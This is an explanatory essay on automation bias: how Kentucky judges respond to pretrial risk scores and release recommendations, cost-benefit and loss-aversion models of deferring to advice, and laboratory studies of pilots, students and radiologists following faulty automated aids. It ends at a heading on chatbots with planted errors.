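# Automation bias and the pull of the easy recommendation in courts and everyday life

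## What automation bias is and how a risk score reaches a judge

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information, even when the aid is wrong. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits. They now look for it wherever a computer or scoring sheet suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision, including in courts that decide whether to jail people before trial.

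In Kentucky, judges usually make that decision by telephone. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, an officer of the state's pretrial services agency calls a judge and gives the person's name and age, the charges, the police report's account of the incident, and a risk level (low, moderate or high). The defendant is not on the line, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From June 2011 the officer also passed on a recommended action, which for low- or moderate-risk defendants was release without having to post money bail. A judge departing from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to the economist Alex Albright in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025).

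A decision made in those few minutes can keep a defendant in jail until trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot pay has no bondsman to turn to. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

People can agree with a recommendation effortlessly but need a few words to disagree. Researchers want to know whether this small difference in effort, or the comfort of having a recommendation to point to, changes people's decisions, and whether it makes those decisions worse.

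### Automation bias and its neighbors

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and NASA's Ames Research Center to study what happens when computers take over monitoring flight systems. They suspected that these aids removed some human errors but created new ones. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, sorts the new errors into two types.

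An omission error is missing a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong recommendation. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both people who never look at the other evidence and people who look at it but discount it. Making that evidence easier to see might help people who never look, but it would do little for those who have read it and trust the machine anyway.

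Suppose a police report describes a threat against a witness, but the scoring sheet has no question about threats and the recommendation is release. A judge who reads about the threat and recognizes that release is a mistake, but follows the recommendation anyway, makes a commission error. If the judge never notices the threat because the score came with no warning, the error is one of omission. The two can be hard to tell apart in a bail decision, because a judge may also take a recommendation to release as a sign that there is no danger.

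Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A judge who has heard many unremarkable "low risk" ratings in a row may stop listening closely to the incident report. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review offers a single model for complacency and automation bias, which earlier researchers had mostly studied separately.

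Some definitions of automation bias assume that the reliance is excessive. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to "over-rely" on an automated system, which leaves open how much reliance would have been right. It is more useful to keep over-reliance as a separate term for following an aid more often than its accuracy and the person's own information justify. Someone who follows a very good aid nearly every time may not be over-relying. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary of even the term "over-reliance" because they think it suggests a misunderstanding of why people make these errors and leads organizations toward training and new procedures that do not address some of the causes.

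The default effect is the tendency to end up with whichever option applies if one does nothing. For example, new employees tend to stay in a pension plan when their employer enrolls them unless they opt out. A bail recommendation is not a default in this sense, because the judge has to announce a decision either way. "Convenience effect" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means any shift toward a suggestion that occurs because accepting it takes less effort than rejecting it, including the effort of typing a justification or thinking the case through. A judge who follows a recommendation because it seems well founded, or because departing from it seems risky, shows no convenience effect, though the court record would look the same.

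### From a checklist to a category

The risk level in the Kentucky call came from a sheet of twelve yes-or-no questions, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. The state's pretrial agency built it by fitting a regression to its own records. The regression, a statistical model, estimated how strongly each factor was associated with pretrial misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. Between March 2011 and June 2013, officers added up points as follows.

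| Answer that adds points | Points |
| --- | --- |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Open warrant or past failure to appear, felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
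| Past failure to appear, criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior violent crime convictions | 1 |
| On probation or parole from a felony conviction | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard only the risk level.

A man with a pending case (7 points), an old misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and no verified address (2) scores 13, which is moderate risk. From June 2011, the recommendation was to release him without money bail. If he also has no verified means of support, he scores 14, which is high risk, and no recommendation applies. Defendants with 6 points and 13 points both reach the judge labeled "moderate."

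The weights are estimates, and they have changed over time. Until 18 March 2011, a pending case added 5 points, a missed court date added 4, and the high-risk band began at 13. Under that version, the same man without means of support would have scored 12 and been rated moderate, assuming that someone had vouched for him (the older sheet also had a question about this).

### The Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS

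In July 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed from a dataset of 750,000 observations. According to Albright, more than 40 counties use it. *How the PSA Works*, the official account from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors: age, whether the current offense is violent, any pending charge, and six items on past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. Unlike Kentucky's own earlier tool, the PSA does not consider address or employment.

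The PSA gives separate results for three outcomes. Points for missing court and for a new arrest each convert to a scale from 1 to 6, while points for a new violent arrest determine whether a "violence flag" is present. Cleveland Municipal Court (2017) announced that it had begun using the tool and that Jimmy L. Jackson Jr. was the first judge to work with it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence plays budding role in courtroom bail decisions* describes him looking at the file of an 18-year-old with no criminal record, who had scored two out of six for committing another crime and one out of six for skipping court.

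COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Sources disagree about how it works. Albright describes a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. That finding fits the rest of the field, where most instruments use older statistical methods and a courtroom risk score can usually be calculated by hand. The only working example of more advanced machine learning they could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

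### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the share of correct predictions would be misleading, because if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicted "no" for everybody would be right more than 95 percent of the time.

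*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) found AUCs for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put at 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies of more than 500 people. So a typical pretrial tool ranks a person who will get into trouble as riskier than one who won't about two times in three.

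The reviewers describe these numbers very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call predictive validity typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call performance "poor to moderate". The ranges overlap heavily, so the different descriptions probably reflect different benchmarks more than different tools. Fazel and colleagues also rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias.

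AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool can rank people well and still overestimate everyone's risk. Calibration checks for this by comparing predicted rates with actual rates. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported calibration, both for Static-99, a risk tool for sexual offending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there actually were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a correct forecast.

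Judges would not necessarily do better alone. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that using a predictive algorithm to make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no change in crime. That algorithm was a machine learning model, more elaborate than the checklists in use, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results overall in comparisons of people with machines. But a tool with an AUC near 0.7 makes many mistakes, and a judge who has the police report might catch some of them.

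### Prediction and recommendation

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a defendant's probability of missing court. A recommendation is a proposed action, such as "release". Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a policy choice.

Kentucky's legislature set its line at 14 points. Before the change, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, yet judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4. The incarcerated population had grown for a decade, and legislators wanted more people released. If they had wanted fewer released, they could have set the line at 2 without changing the twelve questions or the points.

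With the PSA, the policy choice is made in a separate local table that matches scores to conditions of release. City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the two six-point scores into a risk level from 1 to 5. A person with the top score for missing court is placed at level 5 regardless of the score for new crime, and a violence flag raises anyone's risk by one level. Another city could treat the same scores differently. APPR (2022), the tool's publisher, advises all jurisdictions never to include detention or financial conditions in the table.

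People often treat the two steps as one. The Intercept (2020) reported that a 29-year-old Kentucky man's moderate risk rating "meant that he would have to pay cash bail". A moderate rating does not require cash bail. A judge imposed it, setting the amount at $15,000.

Albright describes a range of systems. People may decide with no algorithmic information, with a prediction only, or with a prediction and a recommendation, and at the far end a rule decides without human discretion. Kentucky has tried most of this range. Before June 2011 its judges could hear a risk level without a recommendation, and afterwards they heard both. Since January 2017 a version of the automatic rule has applied to some defendants. *Pretrial Services Overview*, by Darcy, Dufeck and colleagues, describes a protocol under which pretrial staff release low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual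 misdemeanors and call a judge only about the rest. For those cases the judge receives the police citation, the criminal history, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation. Because the protocol takes many of the easiest cases away from judges, the harder mix of cases could explain any increase in overridden recommendations after 2017, even if judges' attitude to the scores didn't change.

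### Why each kind of evidence needs its own reading

An acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, doesn't directly measure automation bias because it mixes deference with independent agreement. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges already granted release without money bail to about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. An auditor who compared those decisions with the later recommendation would have found an acceptance rate of about 31 percent, even though the judges had not yet received any recommendation. Court and agency records have this problem throughout.

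A natural experiment compares similar cases with and without a recommendation. Albright's comparison shows that the recommendation itself moved Kentucky judges toward release. Such a study can't easily show whether saved effort or reduced blame influenced the judges, or whether any particular release was a mistake. In a laboratory, the experimenter plants the wrong advice and knows the right answer, so errors are easy to count, but the participants are often students and their decisions don't send anyone to jail. Case reports establish that a certain kind of failure happens, but they don't count the times someone checked and caught the error.

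Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that a tool can outperform judges in a direct comparison and still fail to improve their decisions when it serves as advice, and that even the most accurate recommendation will have little effect on judges who ignore it. People can therefore follow wrong advice at high rates in a laboratory while judges frequently override advice in court.

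## Theory: why an easy recommendation changes a decision

Suppose an officer phones a Kentucky judge about a defendant she would normally hold, adds that the recommendation is release, and she releases him. She may have wanted to save effort, since disagreeing would prolong the call and require a reason. The recommendation may have changed her belief about how risky he is. It may have become her default, or reference point, so that a mistake would feel worse if she had departed from it. Or she may have wanted protection from blame in case he committed a crime after his release.

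The court record looks the same under all four mechanisms, and several can operate at once. Distinguishing them matters because they call for different responses. If the judge is saving effort, making disagreement easier should change what she does. But she may be right to follow the recommendation if she learned something true about the defendant from it.

### When checking is worth the effort

According to the effort explanation, a person checks a recommendation only if the chance of catching an error, multiplied by the harm that error would cause them, exceeds the effort of checking. The chance of catching an error depends on how often the recommendation is wrong and how often a check would reveal it.

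Suppose the recommendations a reviewer receives are wrong 10 percent of the time, and a short check catches half of the errors. Each check has a 5 percent chance of catching an error. If an error does $10,000 of harm, a check prevents $500 of harm on average and takes perhaps $20 of the reviewer's time. But suppose nearly all of the harm falls on somebody else, and the reviewer stands to lose only $100 in embarrassment and paperwork. For her, the check is worth $5 and costs $20, so she skips it. She would start checking only if she bore more than $400 of the harm, or 4 percent. Bail decisions are similar, because if the judge holds a defendant needlessly, the defendant serves the days in jail.

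Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formal version of the rule for workers who can hand a task to an AI system. They call the net benefit of checking the "verification surplus":

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here 1 − p_a is the chance that the AI is wrong, and b + ℓ is what the worker gains by succeeding rather than failing. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which costs C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s reveals an error, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. Since each extra bit of effort reveals less and costs more, the best choice may be a quick look for obvious errors.

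The worker and the institution put different numbers into this formula. In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30 percent of the weight that she does. The worker therefore has reason to stop checking before the institution would want her to. In the model, a slightly better ability to spot errors can also make delegating attractive enough that a worker switches from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. The institution can then end up worse off than it was without AI, even though the worker reasons correctly.

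Better tools make the incentive problem harder. If the reviewer's tool is wrong 1 percent of the time instead of 10, a check prevents $50 of harm on average. The check is still worth its $20 cost, but the reviewer will do it only if she bears more than 40 percent of the harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people may relax so much when working with a very good algorithm that their joint performance is worse than it would be with a weaker one.

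There is some direct evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the AI's explanations were easier to check, and when a correct answer paid more. Adding an explanation made no difference in easy mazes but reduced agreement with wrong answers in harder ones, presumably because checking the explanation then took much less work than solving the maze.

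A maze task with a cash bonus is very different from a bail decision, but the results do count against the idea that people accept automated advice regardless of the consequences. People need not weigh those consequences consciously, either. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with a cost-benefit explanation, because telling people to be careful doesn't reduce the effort of checking.

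### Reasonable reliance and bias

If the reviewer's tool is wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, a $20 check prevents $10 of harm on average, so it is sensible for her to skip it. She will then approve some errors that she could have caught, and each will look careless afterwards.

With a 10 percent error rate and $100 at stake, the same reviewer checks too little from the public's point of view. Her reasoning is still sound given her incentives, so a course on automation bias would probably do little for her. Giving her a larger stake in the result, or a faster way to check, might do more. We can call her reasoning biased if she skips checks that would be worthwhile even to her, for example because she assumes an error rate of 1 percent after seeing records with a rate of 10 percent. We can say the same of a reviewer who reads strong contrary evidence and discounts it without a reason, since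 she has already done the work of checking.

In breast cancer screening, relying on software can be sensible and still lead to missed cancers. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People who read mammograms with this software learn, correctly, that an area without a mark probably contains no cancer, so they may search it less thoroughly. They may also require stronger signs before recalling a patient whose images have no marks, because a screening program can't handle too many false recalls. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance". A reader who works this way can miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some that she would have found without the software.

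They also found harmful effects among readers who said they distrusted the tool. One possible explanation is that the tool makes so many obviously false marks that the reader dismisses them all, including a true one. In that case, the tool contributes to the error even though the reader didn't trust it too much.

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition mixes up different problems. A person may misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, or may know it and still fail to recognize the cases in which their own judgment is better. The paper instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong. The maze studies show that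 people respond to the effort involved, but by this standard, their agreement with wrong answers doesn't show how much of their reliance was unreasonable.

### How a recommendation changes belief

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent should often raise her estimate if a tool then recommends jailing him, because the tool may draw on patterns in thousands of past cases that no judge could have seen. How far she should move depends on how accurate the tool is and how much of its information she already has. If she and the tool have both counted a missed court date against the defendant, she needs to avoid counting it twice.

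If judges are learning in this way, they should respond more when the tool is accurate and when they know little about the case. They should not respond to a recommendation that follows mechanically from a risk level they have already heard, because it contains nothing new about the defendant. Kentucky's 2011 change came close to that situation, and Albright uses it to test whether recommendations change decisions by changing judges' beliefs or by changing the consequences judges face.

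Anchoring is a less reasonable way for belief to change. A person's estimate stays too close to a number they have seen, even if that number deserves little weight. If a judge sees "4 out of 6" before she has thought about the case, she may start from there and adjust too little. If anchoring occurs, people who record their own estimate before seeing the tool's number should follow the tool less.

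The evidence is mixed on whether it matters if people see advice before or after making their own judgment. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed advice more closely if they saw it before giving a provisional judgment. But in an experiment on predicting re-arrest by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants who made their own prediction first were not clearly more or less accurate than those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed that experiment and found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so they think the apparent similarity should be reexamined.

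### A model of costly disagreement

A recommendation can also change a decision without changing anyone's belief about the defendant. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the recommendation. It could be worse because it feels like a loss or because other people blame the decision-maker for it.

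Start with a judge who has no recommendation. Let c_I be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and c_II the cost of releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. If the judge thinks the chance of trouble is p, releasing has an expected cost of p × c_II and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. She releases if the first is no greater than the second, which works out to:

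p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

With c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, she releases anyone whose risk she puts at 25 percent or less.

Now add the recommendation. If she releases someone against a "jail" recommendation and it goes badly, she suffers an additional cost, Δ_II. If she jails someone against a "release" recommendation and he would have behaved, the additional cost is Δ_I. Setting Δ_II = 2 and Δ_I = 1 gives these thresholds:

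| Recommendation | Formula for the threshold | Releases if perceived risk is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 0.25 |
| Jail | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 0.17 |
| Release | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 0.40 |

If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent and has no recommendation, she releases him. This is the better choice, because the expected cost to the public is 0.6 if she releases him and 0.8 if she jails him. If she gets a recommendation to jail him, she jails him. She can make the opposite error with a defendant at 30 percent. The expected cost is 0.7 if she jails him and 0.9 if she releases him, but she releases him if that is the recommendation. Defendants below 17 percent or above 40 percent get the same decision in every row.

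These comparisons hold perceived risk fixed to isolate the effect of the added costs. In practice, the recommendation also changes perceived risk. A recommendation to jail might raise the judge's estimate from 20 to 28 percent, which is above her ordinary 25 percent threshold, so she would jail the defendant even without the added costs. If the new estimate is more accurate, the recommendation has improved her decision.

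The same framework can represent the effort saved by following a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed burden, d, that the decision-maker bears for every departure, whether or not it is a mistake. The threshold becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II) after a recommendation to jail and (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II) after a recommendation to release. With d = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.30. Kentucky's requirement to give a reason is a burden of this kind, since the judge has to write a few words even when she is plainly right to depart.

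We can tell the explanations apart by considering a judge who is certain about a defendant. She has no mistake to fear, so the added costs Δ_I and Δ_II should not affect her. A fixed cost of departing from the recommendation still applies, and if it is large enough, she will follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess think this is less realistic for the settings they have in mind. But if people accept advice they can see is wrong, effort is a better explanation than fear of making a mistake.

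### Loss aversion and blame

The added cost may be psychological. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets the reference point. If a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, the added costs are:

Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II

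With λ = 2, the judge's threshold moves to 0.40 after a recommendation to release and 0.14 after one to jail. Loss aversion therefore predicts a pull toward either recommendation, with a larger added penalty for the more serious mistake. It should operate even if nobody else learns of the decision, which is why experiments on private, everyday defaults are relevant to courts.

Blame works differently because it depends on what other people can see. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation and that person commits a crime, critics can point to the recommendation. If she jails someone who would have behaved, nobody finds out. McLaughlin and Spiess point to the same imbalance in medicine, where an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to bring a malpractice suit. So fear of blame should strongly discourage judges from overruling recommendations to jail, but discourage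 them much less from overruling recommendations to release.

That makes Kentucky, where the recommendations were to release, harder to explain by blame. If Δ_I is close to zero, the judge's threshold stays near 0.25. Blame can still explain a shift if the recommendation means she is blamed less when a release goes wrong. If her c_II falls from 3 to 2, for example, her threshold rises to 0.33. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees, but their equations add costs for disagreement without reducing any for agreement.

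An experimenter could separate the effect of blame from that of loss aversion by varying who will see the decision and the recommendation. Complete privacy should remove the fear of other people's blame but leave loss aversion in place.

### Lost information and the case for silence

A judge may know things that the tool doesn't, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. That knowledge is useful only if it can change the decision. If the threshold after a recommendation to jail is 17 percent, learning something that lowers the judge's estimate of a defendant's risk from 24 to 20 percent doesn't change the decision, even though either figure would have justified release without the recommendation. The harder it is to disagree with the tool, the less the judge's own information affects the decision.

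McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a toy example. The judge and the machine each see a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and neither number gives any information about the other. A defendant gets into trouble exactly when the two add up to 1 or more, so each of them holds half of the answer. The machine recommends jail if its number is above one half. With mistakes again costing 1 and 3, their formulas give these average costs to the public per defendant:

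| Situation | Average cost of mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| Judge decides alone | 0.375 |
| Judge hears a recommendation, with no added cost for disagreeing | 0.188 |
| Same recommendation, with Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 2 | 0.202 |
| Added costs so large that the judge always follows | 0.500 |

The recommendation halves the loss from mistakes if the judge uses it freely, and moderate added losses reduce that benefit only a little. When the added losses are so large that she always follows it, the result is worse than giving her no recommendation. The theory shows that such a point can exist, but not how close real courts are to it, because that depends on how large the added losses are.

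If judges are too reluctant to overrule "jail", designers should make the tool recommend it less often. Even when judges feel no such reluctance, the best advice differs from the best automatic decision. In the toy example, a machine deciding alone should jail anyone whose number is above 0.25. As an adviser, it does best with a cutoff of 0.5, because the judge already accounts for one mistake being worse than the other and learns most from a recommendation that splits the cases evenly.

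The tool could also return "don't know". Suppose it recommends release in the lowest third of its range and jail in the highest third, and makes no recommendation in between. With the added costs from the table, the average cost of mistakes falls from 0.202 to 0.132. Most of this improvement comes from having three possible messages instead of two, which would help any judge. The rest comes from the middle third of cases, where the judge has no recommendation to disagree with and applies her ordinary threshold.

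McLaughlin and Spiess use a second example to show how hiding a risk score can help, even though the judge then has less information. In the example, a mistake in either direction carries a loss of 1, and a defendant's risk is the average of the judge's number and the machine's. The judge sees the machine's number and treats anything above 0.5 as an implied recommendation to jail. Suppose releasing someone against that recommendation carries an added loss of 2. When the machine's number is 0.49, the judge releases anyone she rates at 0.51 or lower, but when it is 0.51, she jails everyone, whatever she knows about them.

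If the tool withholds scores in a narrow band around 0.5, the judge uses her own number and releases those at or below 0.5, which is nearly the right rule for everyone in the band. If the band is narrow enough, this gain outweighs the lost information. This works only if she treats a missing score as neutral. If a tool mostly withheld scores for dangerous defendants, judges would presumably notice and treat a missing score as a warning.

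In the model, the judge and the tool's designer also agree about c_I and c_II. Kentucky's legislators wanted more releases than judges were granting, which suggests that they and the judges disagreed about these values. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that in such cases a pull toward the recommendation may improve decisions by the designer's standard, even though some of the judge's information still goes unused. Whether the pull does harm then depends partly on whose values of c_I and c_II one accepts.

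### Why an acceptance rate does not measure bias

Suppose a tool chooses between two actions in 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. One reviewer catches half of its 100 errors and never rejects a correct recommendation. She accepts 95 percent of the recommendations, and 950 of her final decisions are right. Another reviewer also accepts 95 percent, but she chooses the 50 she rejects at random. About 45 of those were correct and 5 were wrong, so she ends up with about 860 right decisions, fewer than the 900 she would have got by approving everything unread.

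Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow advice from whether they follow it in the right cases. They measure reliance only where the person's own judgment differs from the AI's, because following advice you already agree with doesn't show whether you relied on it. They then compare how often people side with the AI in those cases with how often a rational decision-maker would. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss", which here has nothing to do with treating groups unfairly.

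The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues read an earlier experiment, in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did. Telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped them tell good advice from bad, and it might have made them reject more good advice.

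Both measures require knowing what the person would have decided without the advice. A later framework by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describes each response by the decision the person would make with no recommendation and whether they comply when they get one. An experimenter can find out what people would decide without advice by asking for a judgment before showing it, or by withholding it from some participants. A Kentucky judge hears the recommendation during the call and announces one decision at the end, so an auditor has no earlier judgment to compare it with.

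## Laboratory experiments with automated decision aids

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment on automation bias. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right.

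Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions for another six. The average scores below come from Skitka's report for NASA, except the unaided score on the wrong-instruction events, which is calculated from the totals.

| What the monitor did | Events | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it |
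| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41 percent of the events it did not report, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

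The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasizes that students without a monitor did better, which is true of the planted failures. Over the whole session, though, the monitor helped. It gained students about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and cost them about 6 on the rest. If those rates held, it would have had to fail on about one event in five, instead of one in eight, before students were better off without it. (This counts all events equally, which would be a bad way to treat an engine fire.)

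On average, the students guessed that 82 percent of the monitor's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was infallible. Students with and without the monitor rated the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard, and those with it tracked the target no better, so saved effort isn't an obvious explanation either. But students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of both kinds.

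In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students who worked alone.

### Professional pilots

Aviation Today describes an experiment with pilots, who have far more training than undergraduates. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

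People can know the right rule and fail to apply it, and they may also misremember what they did. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerized aircraft in scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. They found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot with such a memory could honestly report having checked the other instruments, so interviews are a poor way to measure automation bias.

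### Failing to look and failing to see

A better way to measure whether people check an aid's advice is to record what they look at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until the user clicked on them, so the experimenters could see who checked and how thoroughly.

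In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but a minority had opened everything and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues think some of these people saw the contradiction and sided with the aid, while others looked at the reading without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes the same "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in research on software that checks prescriptions.

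Manzey and colleagues also review evidence on whether a recommendation influences people more than a prediction or diagnosis. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. Both improved decisions when they were right and made them worse when they were wrong, but a wrong message did more damage when it included a recommendation. A study of military command decisions had similar results. Yet in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also planned and carried out the repair. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect that adding "release" to a risk level will change decisions, but the findings are inconsistent.

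### Workload, expertise and reliability

By 2012 two reviews had described the main influences on automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gave attention a central role and found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Goddard and colleagues (2012) concluded that experience and confidence in one's own judgment reduce over-reliance, while workload, complexity and time pressure increase it. They considered a general tendency to trust automation the most important factor.

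Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, update this evidence with 35 experiments published since 2015, covering 19,774 participants. Experience still seems to protect against automation bias, but only partly. In one of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In another study, wrong automated readings of heart tracings cut accuracy from 85 to 42 percent among doctors specializing in cardiology and from 86 to 27 percent among other physicians.

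The evidence that confidence protects against automation bias is weaker. Less experienced physicians could be confident and still follow wrong advice, so the protection may come from the expertise that often accompanies confidence. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge came closest to the right level of reliance.

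The difficulty of checking an aid's output seems to matter more than the number of tasks a person is doing at once. Romeo and Conti cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias even when people had only one task, and more of it when the output was hard to verify. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, more accurate aids also produce a higher rate of automation bias, so users are less able to catch the failures that remain, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

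Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants tended to accept advice that fitted what they already believed, a pattern that recurs in experiments on official decisions. Romeo and Conti selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so their review is a good guide to what makes over-reliance worse, but not to how common it is compared with ignoring good advice.

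### Chatbots with planted errors
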